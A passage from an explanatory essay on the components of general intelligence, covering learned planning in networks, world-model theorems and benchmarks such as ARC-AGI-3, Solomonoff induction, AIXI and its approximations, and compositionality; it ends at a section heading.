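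Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to guess what the misleading names stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, and when it planned with its own translations, it succeeded at a high rate. So the model could work out the problem's structure and could plan, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. A planner that used only formal structure wouldn't need to have the names translated.

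The older Qwen 2.5-72B shows the same dependence on familiar words. Debnath and colleagues gave it 40 small Blocksworld problems and replaced more and more of the names with meaningless ones. Its success rate fell from 67.5 percent to 40 percent, though the shortest plans stayed the same.

Meaningful names don't always help, however. Chen and colleagues had language models write a program to guide the search in each domain, instead of writing the plans themselves. With meaningless names, the resulting programs solved noticeably more problems in three domains and fewer in two, and it isn't clear why.

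### Planning inside trained networks

A chain of thought shows some of what a model does, but researchers have also looked for planning in the internal activity of networks that produce no text. The most detailed account concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the inner workings of a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a search procedure or a description of what its moves do.

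Part of the network's memory is a stack of grids, each laid out like the level. The researchers found that many of these grids, which they call path channels, stand for directions. If the "right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will be pushed right. Together, the path channels hold a plan.

Small sets of weights, called plan-extension kernels, build the plan by lengthening each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The kernels for continuing straight are stronger than the ones for turning, so a path normally runs straight until something blocks it. A wall produces negative activity, which the kernels carry back along the path, erasing the dead end so that another route can form. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

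The researchers tested this account by deleting what the path channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent when they did the same to the remaining channels. They also found the same main parts in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

This planner is fairly compact because it reuses a few kinds of kernel across the grid, but it is specific to its domain because its basic elements are pushes up, down, left and right. The network trained on levels of 10 by 10 squares. On a 40-by-40 level, the activity faded along the route, so plans couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Strengthening the weights that maintain the plan let the network solve the larger level, but strengthening them too much left it stuck on wrong routes. Best-first search has no such fade and is limited only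 by time and memory.

The evidence from chess is less complete. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero. They switched off the engine's search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. They gave it about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version couldn't.

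In many of these puzzles, the right move depends on what the player will do after the opponent replies. At the square where that later move would land, the researchers replaced the network's activity with activity from a slightly altered position. In one of the middle layers, the average effect was equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. Doing the same to most other squares had far less effect. A simple classifier could also predict the later move from the network's activity with 92 percent accuracy.

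Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found fainter signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and evidence that the network considers more than one line of play. But the parts of the network that mattered differed with the type of position, which suggests that the network doesn't apply one short procedure everywhere. The study also used puzzles chosen to require look-ahead, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), priors learned in training can override the look-ahead when the two conflict.

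### The search loop and its guidance

Aichmüller and colleagues provide the clearest measure of how much each part contributes to a planner's performance. They used the same search loop, network design and settings in every domain, but trained the guidance from scratch for each one. Their planner solved all 1,000 levels in a standard Sokoban set, examining 207 states on average. LAMA, which uses general-purpose heuristics, also solved them all but examined 3,150 on average. In Blocksworld, after training on problems with fewer than 30 blocks, their planner solved one with 488 blocks without search, by taking whichever action the guidance scored best.

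Learned guidance can make search unnecessary, but the planner may need search to acquire that guidance. On a 24-tile sliding puzzle, one training loop never reached the goal, so it had no successful solutions to learn from.

The search loop is compact, taking only a few lines to write, and it works unchanged on any problem that can be described in PDDL. Some useful guidance, such as ignoring negative effects, is also compact and domain-independent. That approach is hard to beat overall. In tests by Chen and colleagues, LAMA solved 557 of 900 problems across ten domains, while programs that a language model had written separately for each domain solved 563. Those programs solved every problem in six of the domains but none in Sokoban or Floortile, whereas LAMA solved some in all ten.

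The best guidance therefore tends to be specific to a domain, and it is the part of a planner that grows as the planner takes on more domains. Each domain also needs its own accurate description of what each action does. In the PDDL tests, a person had already written that description, but a system acting in the real world usually has to learn it.

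## World modeling

A world model is an internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. MuZero built one as it learned the consequences of its moves in a game.

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators, and networks that predict observations and actions together. Some of these models only continue what they observe, for example by extending a video, while others predict what would follow from a chosen action. The prediction may be an image or a compressed internal description of the situation.

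Having a model of an environment is different from being able to build one, and this difference matters for deciding what belongs in a reasoning core. A cook who has spent ten years in one kitchen knows which burner runs hot and which drawer sticks, but that knowledge doesn't help in another kitchen, whereas the ability to learn a new kitchen quickly is useful everywhere. Models of particular environments are domain-specific, so only the skill of building them is a candidate for the core. However, the most exact results about world modeling concern the models themselves.

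### The transition function

A model of an environment estimates its transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ if the current state is s and the agent takes action a. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens seven times in ten. Then P(open | closed, push) is 0.7 and P(closed | closed, push) is 0.3. In the package-delivery problem, every such probability is 0 or 1 because actions such as driving the truck to London always work.

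An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 of these probabilities, and one with 1,000 states and 5 actions has five million. A good model can summarize many of them at once, because the door behaves the same way whatever is on the stove, but the model still grows with the amount there is to know about the environment.

Zhu adds a symbol e for the environment, so that the next state depends on s, a and e. The agent may not know e and may have to infer it from what happens. A model builder has to handle changes in e, whereas a model of one environment works for only one value.

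### Whether capable agents need a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that intelligent behavior doesn't need a stored model. In his view, the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again at any moment has little need to store a description and reason from it. He built robots out of layers of simple reactions, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering. Agents trained without an explicit world model have since learned to handle a wide range of tasks, which seems to support his view.

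Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a large class of general agents have a world model, even if they were not built with one. Their theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent sees the whole state and pursues whatever goal it is given. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.

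The theorem assumes that the agent is competent, but assumes nothing about how it works inside or how it learned. Competent means that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent succeeds at least (1 − d) times as often as the best possible agent, where d is its failure rate. For example, if the best possible agent would succeed 50 percent of the time, an agent with d = 0.2 must succeed at least 40 percent of the time.

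The proof extracts the probabilities by offering the agent pairs of bets. Suppose the robot has to push the sticky door ten times, with the door closing in between. It can bet that the door will open at most r times or more than r times, and its first move commits it to one of the bets. The robot can't influence the outcome, so a perfect robot picks the more likely bet. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 percent chance, so the robot picks that. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62 percent chance, so it switches. A switch at 7 out of 10 indicates a probability of about 0.7, which can be estimated from the robot's choices without looking inside it.

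An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but not by much. With d = 0.5 it can choose either bet when r is 6 or 7, because in both cases the worse bet is still more than half as likely as the better one. At r = 5 it must still choose "more than", and by r = 8 it must choose "at most". Longer goals locate the switch more precisely. Richens and colleagues show that an estimate of any transition probability P recovered in this way is off by at most

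√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the limit on the estimate's error is about 0.07 if the agent is perfect and 0.10 if d = 0.5. So even an agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must contain a fairly accurate estimate. The bound is much looser, relative to P, for rare events. If P is 0.001, a perfect agent's estimate can be off by 0.0045, over four times the probability, so a very capable agent can lack any useful estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

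Real agents usually fail some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, so the researchers also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent had at least one goal it never achieved, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

None of this applies to an agent whose goals all concern the next state. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It can know that pushing opens a door more often than pulling without knowing how often either works. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing useful about any single probability.

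Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that chose between the bets by tossing a coin would win half the time whatever the probabilities were, so it would always do at least half as well as the best possible agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

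These theorems show that if an agent is already competent in its environment, its behavior encodes the transition probabilities of that environment. They don't show that world modeling is a compact skill. If someone moves the robot to a building with different doors, the guarantee doesn't apply until the robot is competent there too. The robot could have acquired its knowledge through a short general method, through years of trial and error, or from a programmer who typed in every number. If anything, the result supports Feigenbaum, because it implies that competence at long tasks in a domain requires detailed knowledge of that domain.

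Brooks's position is also less clearly wrong than it first appears. He objected to building robots around an explicit model, and an agent can satisfy the theorem without a separate part that an engineer would call a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove the information is present in the agent's behavior, not that the agent plans with it.

### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the law of force that explains the ellipses and applies to much more than planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

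Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions of the planets' next positions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had organized its knowledge around Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn to predict the force. The researchers were testing the transformer's inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of its data over others that fit equally well.

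The network did badly. The researchers looked for the formula that best described its force predictions and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which ignores distance. A much simpler method, which predicted each force from the most similar known cases, recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the researchers gave it the true masses, positions and velocities.

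That comparison was somewhat unfair to the transformer, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit and so can't be inferred from the trajectory. The researchers partly compensated by including two known force values from each test system in the extra training. They also tested two bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion, and the transformer's implied law was still wrong.

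Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn about as much of the board as they need for their original task. One network nearly always proposed legal moves, but when the researchers trained it to reconstruct the board, it often got the position wrong. The wrong boards frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training text must have included Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, with no hint that the values were forces, and had to predict the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, covering only five solar systems, and the models are now far behind the best current ones.

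Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the original failure to the way Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and at the start of training the symbols for neighboring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, its internal map of space was too blurred to measure distance, so the network was unlikely to find a force that depends on it.

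Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as continuous numbers instead. Small errors then built up from one prediction to the next, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training fixed this, because the network had to learn to predict from slightly wrong inputs. The network then predicted orbits accurately, but by Kepler's method. When it was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the gravitational force only roughly.

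When the researchers cut the window to two positions, this pattern reversed. A simple readout of the network's activity now matched the force with an R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect, while the figure for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r(t) is its position and a(t) its acceleration. The two past positions supply the first two terms directly. Only the acceleration is left to work out, and gravity determines it.

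This partly answers Vafa and colleagues. The original test measured whether a quantity guides what a network learns next, and a quantity can be readable from the network's activity without doing that. Liu and colleagues also gave every orbit the same central mass, so the force depended only on distance.

The researchers describe their changes as simple and general, though some apply more widely than others. Training with noise should help any system that has to build on its own imperfect predictions. Continuous inputs suit temperatures and robot arms but have no obvious use in chess or contract law. The two-position window is the most specific to physics. The researchers chose it because Newton's law determines the next position from the current position and velocity. A preference for recent information might be useful in many domains, but the right amount of history varies. A chess player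 can mostly ignore how a position arose, while a lawyer may need a clause the parties agreed to ten years ago.

A learner also couldn't have found the right window by trying several and keeping the best predictor. The long window gave more accurate orbits, so the learner would have ended up with Kepler's method. Someone who already knew the physics had to supply part of what led the network to it.

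### Building a model of a new environment

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, comes closer to a general model builder. It records its experience in an environment and trains a network to compress each observation into an internal state and predict the next state and the reward. It improves its choice of actions by practicing on sequences that the network generates, then gathers more experience in the environment. Using the same settings for every task, DreamerV3 performed well on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control and collecting diamonds in Minecraft.

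DreamerV3's learning procedure needed no adjustment between domains, but the world models it built didn't carry over. Hafner and colleagues trained it from scratch for each task, often on millions of steps of experience, and the environment had to supply a reward. By contrast, a person can often work out a new game, including its goal, in minutes.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that had previously published static puzzles about inferring rules from examples, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test this ability. The benchmark consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning, and the benchmark measures how many actions this takes. People can solve every game. According to R&D World, every frontier model scored below 1 percent at launch, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50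 percent.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examines 160 runs by the two models, which still scored below 1 percent on the benchmark. Most often, a model identified what an action did but never turned this into a useful rule. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth step that one control rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never concluded that it should rotate the bucket before pouring to copy the target picture.

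The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves testing the wrong rules. Sometimes a wrong theory worked for a while. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game using the wrong theory that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second, where it had to push things and match shapes.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model kept notes while playing, in a shorthand it invented for each game. The notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. For instance, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was part of a plan for adjusting two colored mechanisms.

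ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. Another of its programs checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This is fairly direct evidence of model building, since Astra wrote its model down, tested it and extended it.

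Astra's score depended heavily on how much it could remember. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored 62.7 percent. An adapted setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories raised its best score to 99.9 percent. Even at the lowest reasoning effort setting, Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapted setup. It seems to have lost most of its points in the standard setup by forgetting what it had worked out. In one run with the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

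In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with the adapted setup. Models from Google and Anthropic have also passed 97 percent. Smaller models mostly remain far behind, even when they are good at static puzzles. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. So a model that can infer a rule from prepared examples can't necessarily discover rules by acting.

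Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, welcomed Astra's notes as a vindication. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. This matters because if OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, its skill could be narrower than the scores suggest.

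The ARC-AGI-3 games are also unusually easy to model. Their rules are fixed and deterministic, and everything that matters fits on a page of notes. An agent learning how a disease responds to a drug gets slower and noisier feedback, and it can't return the patient to an earlier state to try again. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that one system can build models of many unfamiliar environments if those environments have simple rules and give prompt feedback.

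A model builder proposes rules, uses them to make predictions, compares those with what happens and revises the rules. The failures that ARC Prize found in May had more to do with which rules the models considered. Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but kept returning to other games it might be playing. A general model builder therefore needs a way to decide which rules to consider in a domain it has never seen. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal solution, which is to consider every rule a computer could follow and give more weight to the shorter ones.

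## Universal induction and expected-utility agents

Solomonoff's proposal needs a measure of how simple a rule is, and the one he used is the length of a computer program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p, and U is the reference machine, a fixed computer that can imitate any other. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string recording a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because very few strings of that length have much shorter programs.

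### Weighing programs by length

Solomonoff's prior gives every sequence x a weight M(x), which is a sum over all the programs whose output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. M(x) is also the probability that U prints output beginning with x when coin flips determine its program. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) repeats an old analogy in which a monkey at a typewriter has to type every character of Shakespeare correctly, but a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that prints Shakespeare. The second is more likely because English has patterns that a program can use.

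Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol by comparing the weights of the possible continuations. Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs print it (in reality there are infinitely many). A 5-bit program continues the pattern with 0, and a 9-bit program breaks it with 1. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the method assigns 0 a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent.

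If the reference machine is instead one on which the pattern-breaking program takes 5 bits and the other takes 9, the probability of 0 drops to 1/17. The data give no reason to prefer either machine.

The choice of machine matters less with enough data. If the next symbol is 0, the pattern-breaking program is ruled out on either machine. More generally, switching machines changes the complexity of every string by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that this amount can be large compared with the length of a short string.

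### The limit on total error

Solomonoff proved that if the data come from any computable source μ, which may include randomness, then

Σₜ E[ Σₐ ( M(a | past) − μ(a | past) )² ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The left side squares the difference between the predicted and true probability of each symbol a, then adds up the expected results over infinitely many time steps t. The right side is finite. If the shortest program for the source is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most 693. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, an error of 0.1 in both probabilities adds 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 35,000, even in an endless sequence.

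Suppose the source has no randomness and the method always predicts the symbol with more weight behind it. Each wrong prediction eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below the true program's weight of 2^(−K), so the method can be wrong at most K times.

This limit on errors requires no prior knowledge of the source. But it doesn't determine when the errors will occur, and for a source with a 1,000-bit program, the first 1,000 predictions could all be wrong. The limit also grows with the complexity of the source, so a domain with many independent facts and rules can take a lot of data to learn. Experience in another domain helps if it shares enough structure with the new domain to shorten the new domain's program.

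### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any universal method. If every sequence of 1,000 bits is equally likely, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, so no predictor can beat a coin flip on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search in 1997. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* quotes a statement of their theorem, according to which it holds exactly when shuffling the candidate solutions would leave the probability of each problem unchanged. Under that condition, finding a good solution gives no information about where to look for a better one.

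Our world is clearly not a uniform draw of this kind. Fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-bit strings can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string, so a uniform draw almost always produces noise. Bloem argues that the theorem does not apply to a predictor whose data come from a computational process combined with a source of randomness. This assumption is very weak, but it is enough for Solomonoff's limit on error to hold.

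The reply works as a defense of universal prediction, but it doesn't show that a single efficient method exists. Even a computable world can take an enormous program to describe, and the theorem about error doesn't account for the time needed to find that program.

### AIXI

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action. At each step t, his agent, AIXI, takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. If its last step is m, it chooses

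aₜ = arg max_{aₜ} Σ_{eₜ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₜ + … + rₘ) Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program p, or possible environment, that would produce the percepts e₁ to eₘ when given the actions a₁ to aₘ. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maximums work backward from the last step. Each sum averages over what the agent might perceive, and each maximum selects the agent's best action. The arg max gives the action that begins the best plan.

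Suppose two programs fit everything an agent has seen, again with weights of 16 to 1. In both, pulling the left lever gives a reward of 1. The right lever gives 0 in the more likely program and 10 in the other. With one pull remaining, AIXI pulls the left lever, because the right lever's expected reward is only 10/17 (about 0.59). With two pulls remaining, it tries the right lever first, because the result reveals which program is true and lets it choose the better lever for the second pull. The expected total is 36/17 (about 2.12), compared with 2 for pulling left twice. AIXI therefore explores without a separate rule for exploration.

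AIXI's formula treats actions as inputs to the programs, not as data to predict. Genewein and colleagues describe the error this avoids. A model trained on records of guides who knew the way may turn left on a guess, then treat that turn as evidence that left is correct, because left turns in the records usually were.

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence in 2007. The score of a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, is

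Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward that π earns in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The simplest environments count most, so a program that only plays chess earns little credit for it. AIXI gets the highest possible score by construction, provided that the agent and the test use the same reference machine.

### Expected utility

AIXI maximizes expected reward. The standard argument for maximizing an expected quantity is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are outcomes with known probabilities, and makes four assumptions:

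- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences don't run in a circle.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when the same chance of some third lottery replaces part of each.

If these hold, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

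The theorem constrains the form of an agent's choices but gives no method for making them. A beginner and a grandmaster who care only about winning can both satisfy all four assumptions, since each prefers a higher chance of winning to a lower one. The grandmaster plays better because she knows which moves give her a higher chance. The theorem takes those probabilities as given, although finding them is most of the difficulty in choosing well.

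If outcomes can be whole histories, any behavior maximizes expected utility under some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to histories containing exactly that behavior and 0 to the rest. Even an agent that looks incompetent can therefore be described as an expected-utility maximizer.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a utility function over histories. To guarantee that a best policy exists, it requires the function to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future make very little difference. Without continuity, an agent might get more utility the longer it waits to press a button, but none if it never presses it. No policy would then be best, because the agent could always do better by pressing the button one step later.

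### What the short definition contains

AIXI has the shortest definition of any candidate here, and the definition is the same in every domain. But no computer can run it. Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will ever print x, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has run for a long time will eventually print something or run forever. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate, but there is no way to tell how close the estimate is to the exact value.

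Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, which outperforms any other agent limited to programs of length l and running time t. AIXItl considers every program within those limits that has been proved never to overestimate its own future reward. At each step, it runs all of these programs and takes the action output by the one with the highest estimate.

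The running time is of order t·2^l. If l is 100 bits, about enough to store a 12-letter word, there are roughly 10^30 programs. A computer that could run a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action.

AIXItl also shows how a one-line definition can amount to running every specialized program. If l is large enough, the collection includes chess engines, route planners and programs for medical diagnosis, and the general part only has to run them and choose among them. AIXI does the same with environments, since its sum includes a detailed simulation of every computable domain. AIXI is quick to state because its definition refers to "every program" without listing them, but it would work more like an ensemble.

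### Choosing the reference machine

A poor choice of reference machine does limited damage to prediction, because its effect fades as more data come in, but it can damage AIXI's performance permanently. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by constructing reference machines that make the agent fail.

A "dogmatic" machine can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π. It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives no reward forever after any deviation. While AIXI follows π, this environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of environments, so AIXI never sees evidence against it. If the environment's weight is 99 percent and rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating is worth at most about 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π as long as its expected reward from doing so is higher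 than that. For example, it could keep predicting only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The dogmatic machine is still universal, and a program for the ordinary machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on it. Leike and Hutter also show that on some machines doing nothing earns nearly the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, while an AIXI built with a bad machine can score close to the minimum on a test that uses an ordinary one. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Their machines are artificial, but nobody has found a principled way to exclude them. Requiring a machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine still leaves open which standard machine to choose.

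A predictor observes the next symbol regardless of its prediction, while an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes. Forcing AIXI to explore more can therefore correct a bad prior, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. But some environments contain traps the agent can't escape, so it may need to know something about its surroundings before it can explore safely.

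### Approximations that run

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run. They planned with Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaZero later combined with a neural network. For induction, they replaced the set of all programs with models in which the next percept depends on a limited stretch of recent history, and used context tree weighting to average over a huge number of these models efficiently.

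The games in their longer paper, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), include tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent can't see the whole maze. The agent learned from its observations and rewards without being given the rules. It played the smaller games well, but its Pac-Man play was far from optimal. Making the agent practical meant giving up most of AIXI's universality, since its set of models excludes rules that depend on something too far in the past.

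Other researchers have removed AIXI's explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues describe Self-AIXI, which learns to predict its own future actions and improves on them one step at a time. Its expected performance approaches AIXI's in the long run. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) presents an agent that predicts the total reward following each action without modeling the environment. So even an idealized universal agent doesn't have to search explicitly through future actions, though both designs still need a very powerful method of induction.

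Neural networks are another way to approximate Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict their output. In theory, a perfect learner would converge on Solomonoff's method as the limits on the programs rose. Larger networks predicted better, and the transformers became slightly more accurate on 15 unfamiliar tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

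The same researchers also trained networks on simpler sources, for which context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions. The largest transformer matched this method almost exactly on sequences of 256 symbols, but the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024. They had learned to give the right answers at the lengths used in training, but had not learned a procedure that works at any length, as context tree weighting does.

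Bloem used randomly initialized neural networks in place of random programs. A transformer trained on their output predicted real text and computer code better than chance without having seen any, and it improved with size. But it never learned a simple test pattern in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that such gaps can remain even after nearly perfect training. Let η be a learned predictor's extra prediction loss, in bits, over the ideal one. The weighted average of the additional squared error across environments is at most about 0.7η, but in a single environment μ the additional error can be on the order of η·2^K(μ). If η is 0.001 and K(μ) is 20, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 14, while the learned predictor's can be around 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

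The proof replaces the learner's predictions with coin flips after an opening sequence that is very rare in training. This hardly affects average performance, but it ruins performance in an environment that always begins with that sequence. Li and Teng show that training more on the neglected environment fixes the problem. If that environment makes up 1 percent of the training data, the limit in the example falls from about 1,000 to about 7. So a learner that approximates a universal method may still need training in each domain that matters.

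Genewein and colleagues argue that language models are among the most practical approximations to Solomonoff's method so far, because predicting varied text well requires inferring whatever process produced it. Their best evidence comes from compression, since any good predictor can compress data. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, compressed images to 48.0 percent of their original size and audio to 21.0 percent, compared with 61.7 percent for PNG, a specialized image format, and 30.3 percent for FLAC, a specialized audio format.

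These figures exclude the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the test data came to one gigabyte. Networks with up to 20 million parameters can beat the standard formats even with their own size included, but only on the kinds of data they trained on. In these experiments, only the far larger Chinchilla generalized to new kinds of data.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that good compression doesn't show that a model weighs programs by their length, because a model can also compress well by learning which symbols tend to follow which. For example, if the sequence 123456789101112… is written out far enough, every digit is about equally common, and so is every pair of digits. Those frequencies are useless for prediction, yet a very short program prints the whole sequence.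 Bloem's model, tested on sequences of this kind, did only slightly better than a model based on such frequencies.

The objection is right about what compression can prove, but a language model can also discover real procedures. It must do this without trying every program. One way to reduce the search is to build new programs from parts that have worked before.

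## Combining known parts in new ways

Someone who understands "jump", "walk" and "walk twice" also understands "jump twice", even if they have never heard it. This is systematic compositionality, the ability to work out what a new combination means from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together. Twenty verbs and twenty modifiers make 400 two-word commands, but a learner with this ability needs to learn only the 40 words and a rule for combining them.

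### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the ability to combine known parts in new ways to argue that the mind is not a neural network of the kind then popular. Every English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book might be able to say only one, because they learn each phrase separately. Likewise, anyone who can think one of these thoughts can think the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by proposing that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.

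In the networks they had in mind, one unit might stand for John loving the girl and another for the girl loving John. The units share no parts, so a network could have either one without the other. Training could produce both units, but the design did not guarantee that it would.

Some critics replied that human thought is less systematic than this. Others defended the networks, including Chater and Oaksford (1990), who pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that researchers had already made many attempts to represent structure in them. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that such a network would only be a new way of building a symbolic system. This objection matters for a theory of the mind, but much less for a reasoning core, since a network that implements a symbolic procedure still has the procedure. For AI, the open question was whether training would produce such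 a procedure.

### Parts, roles and bindings

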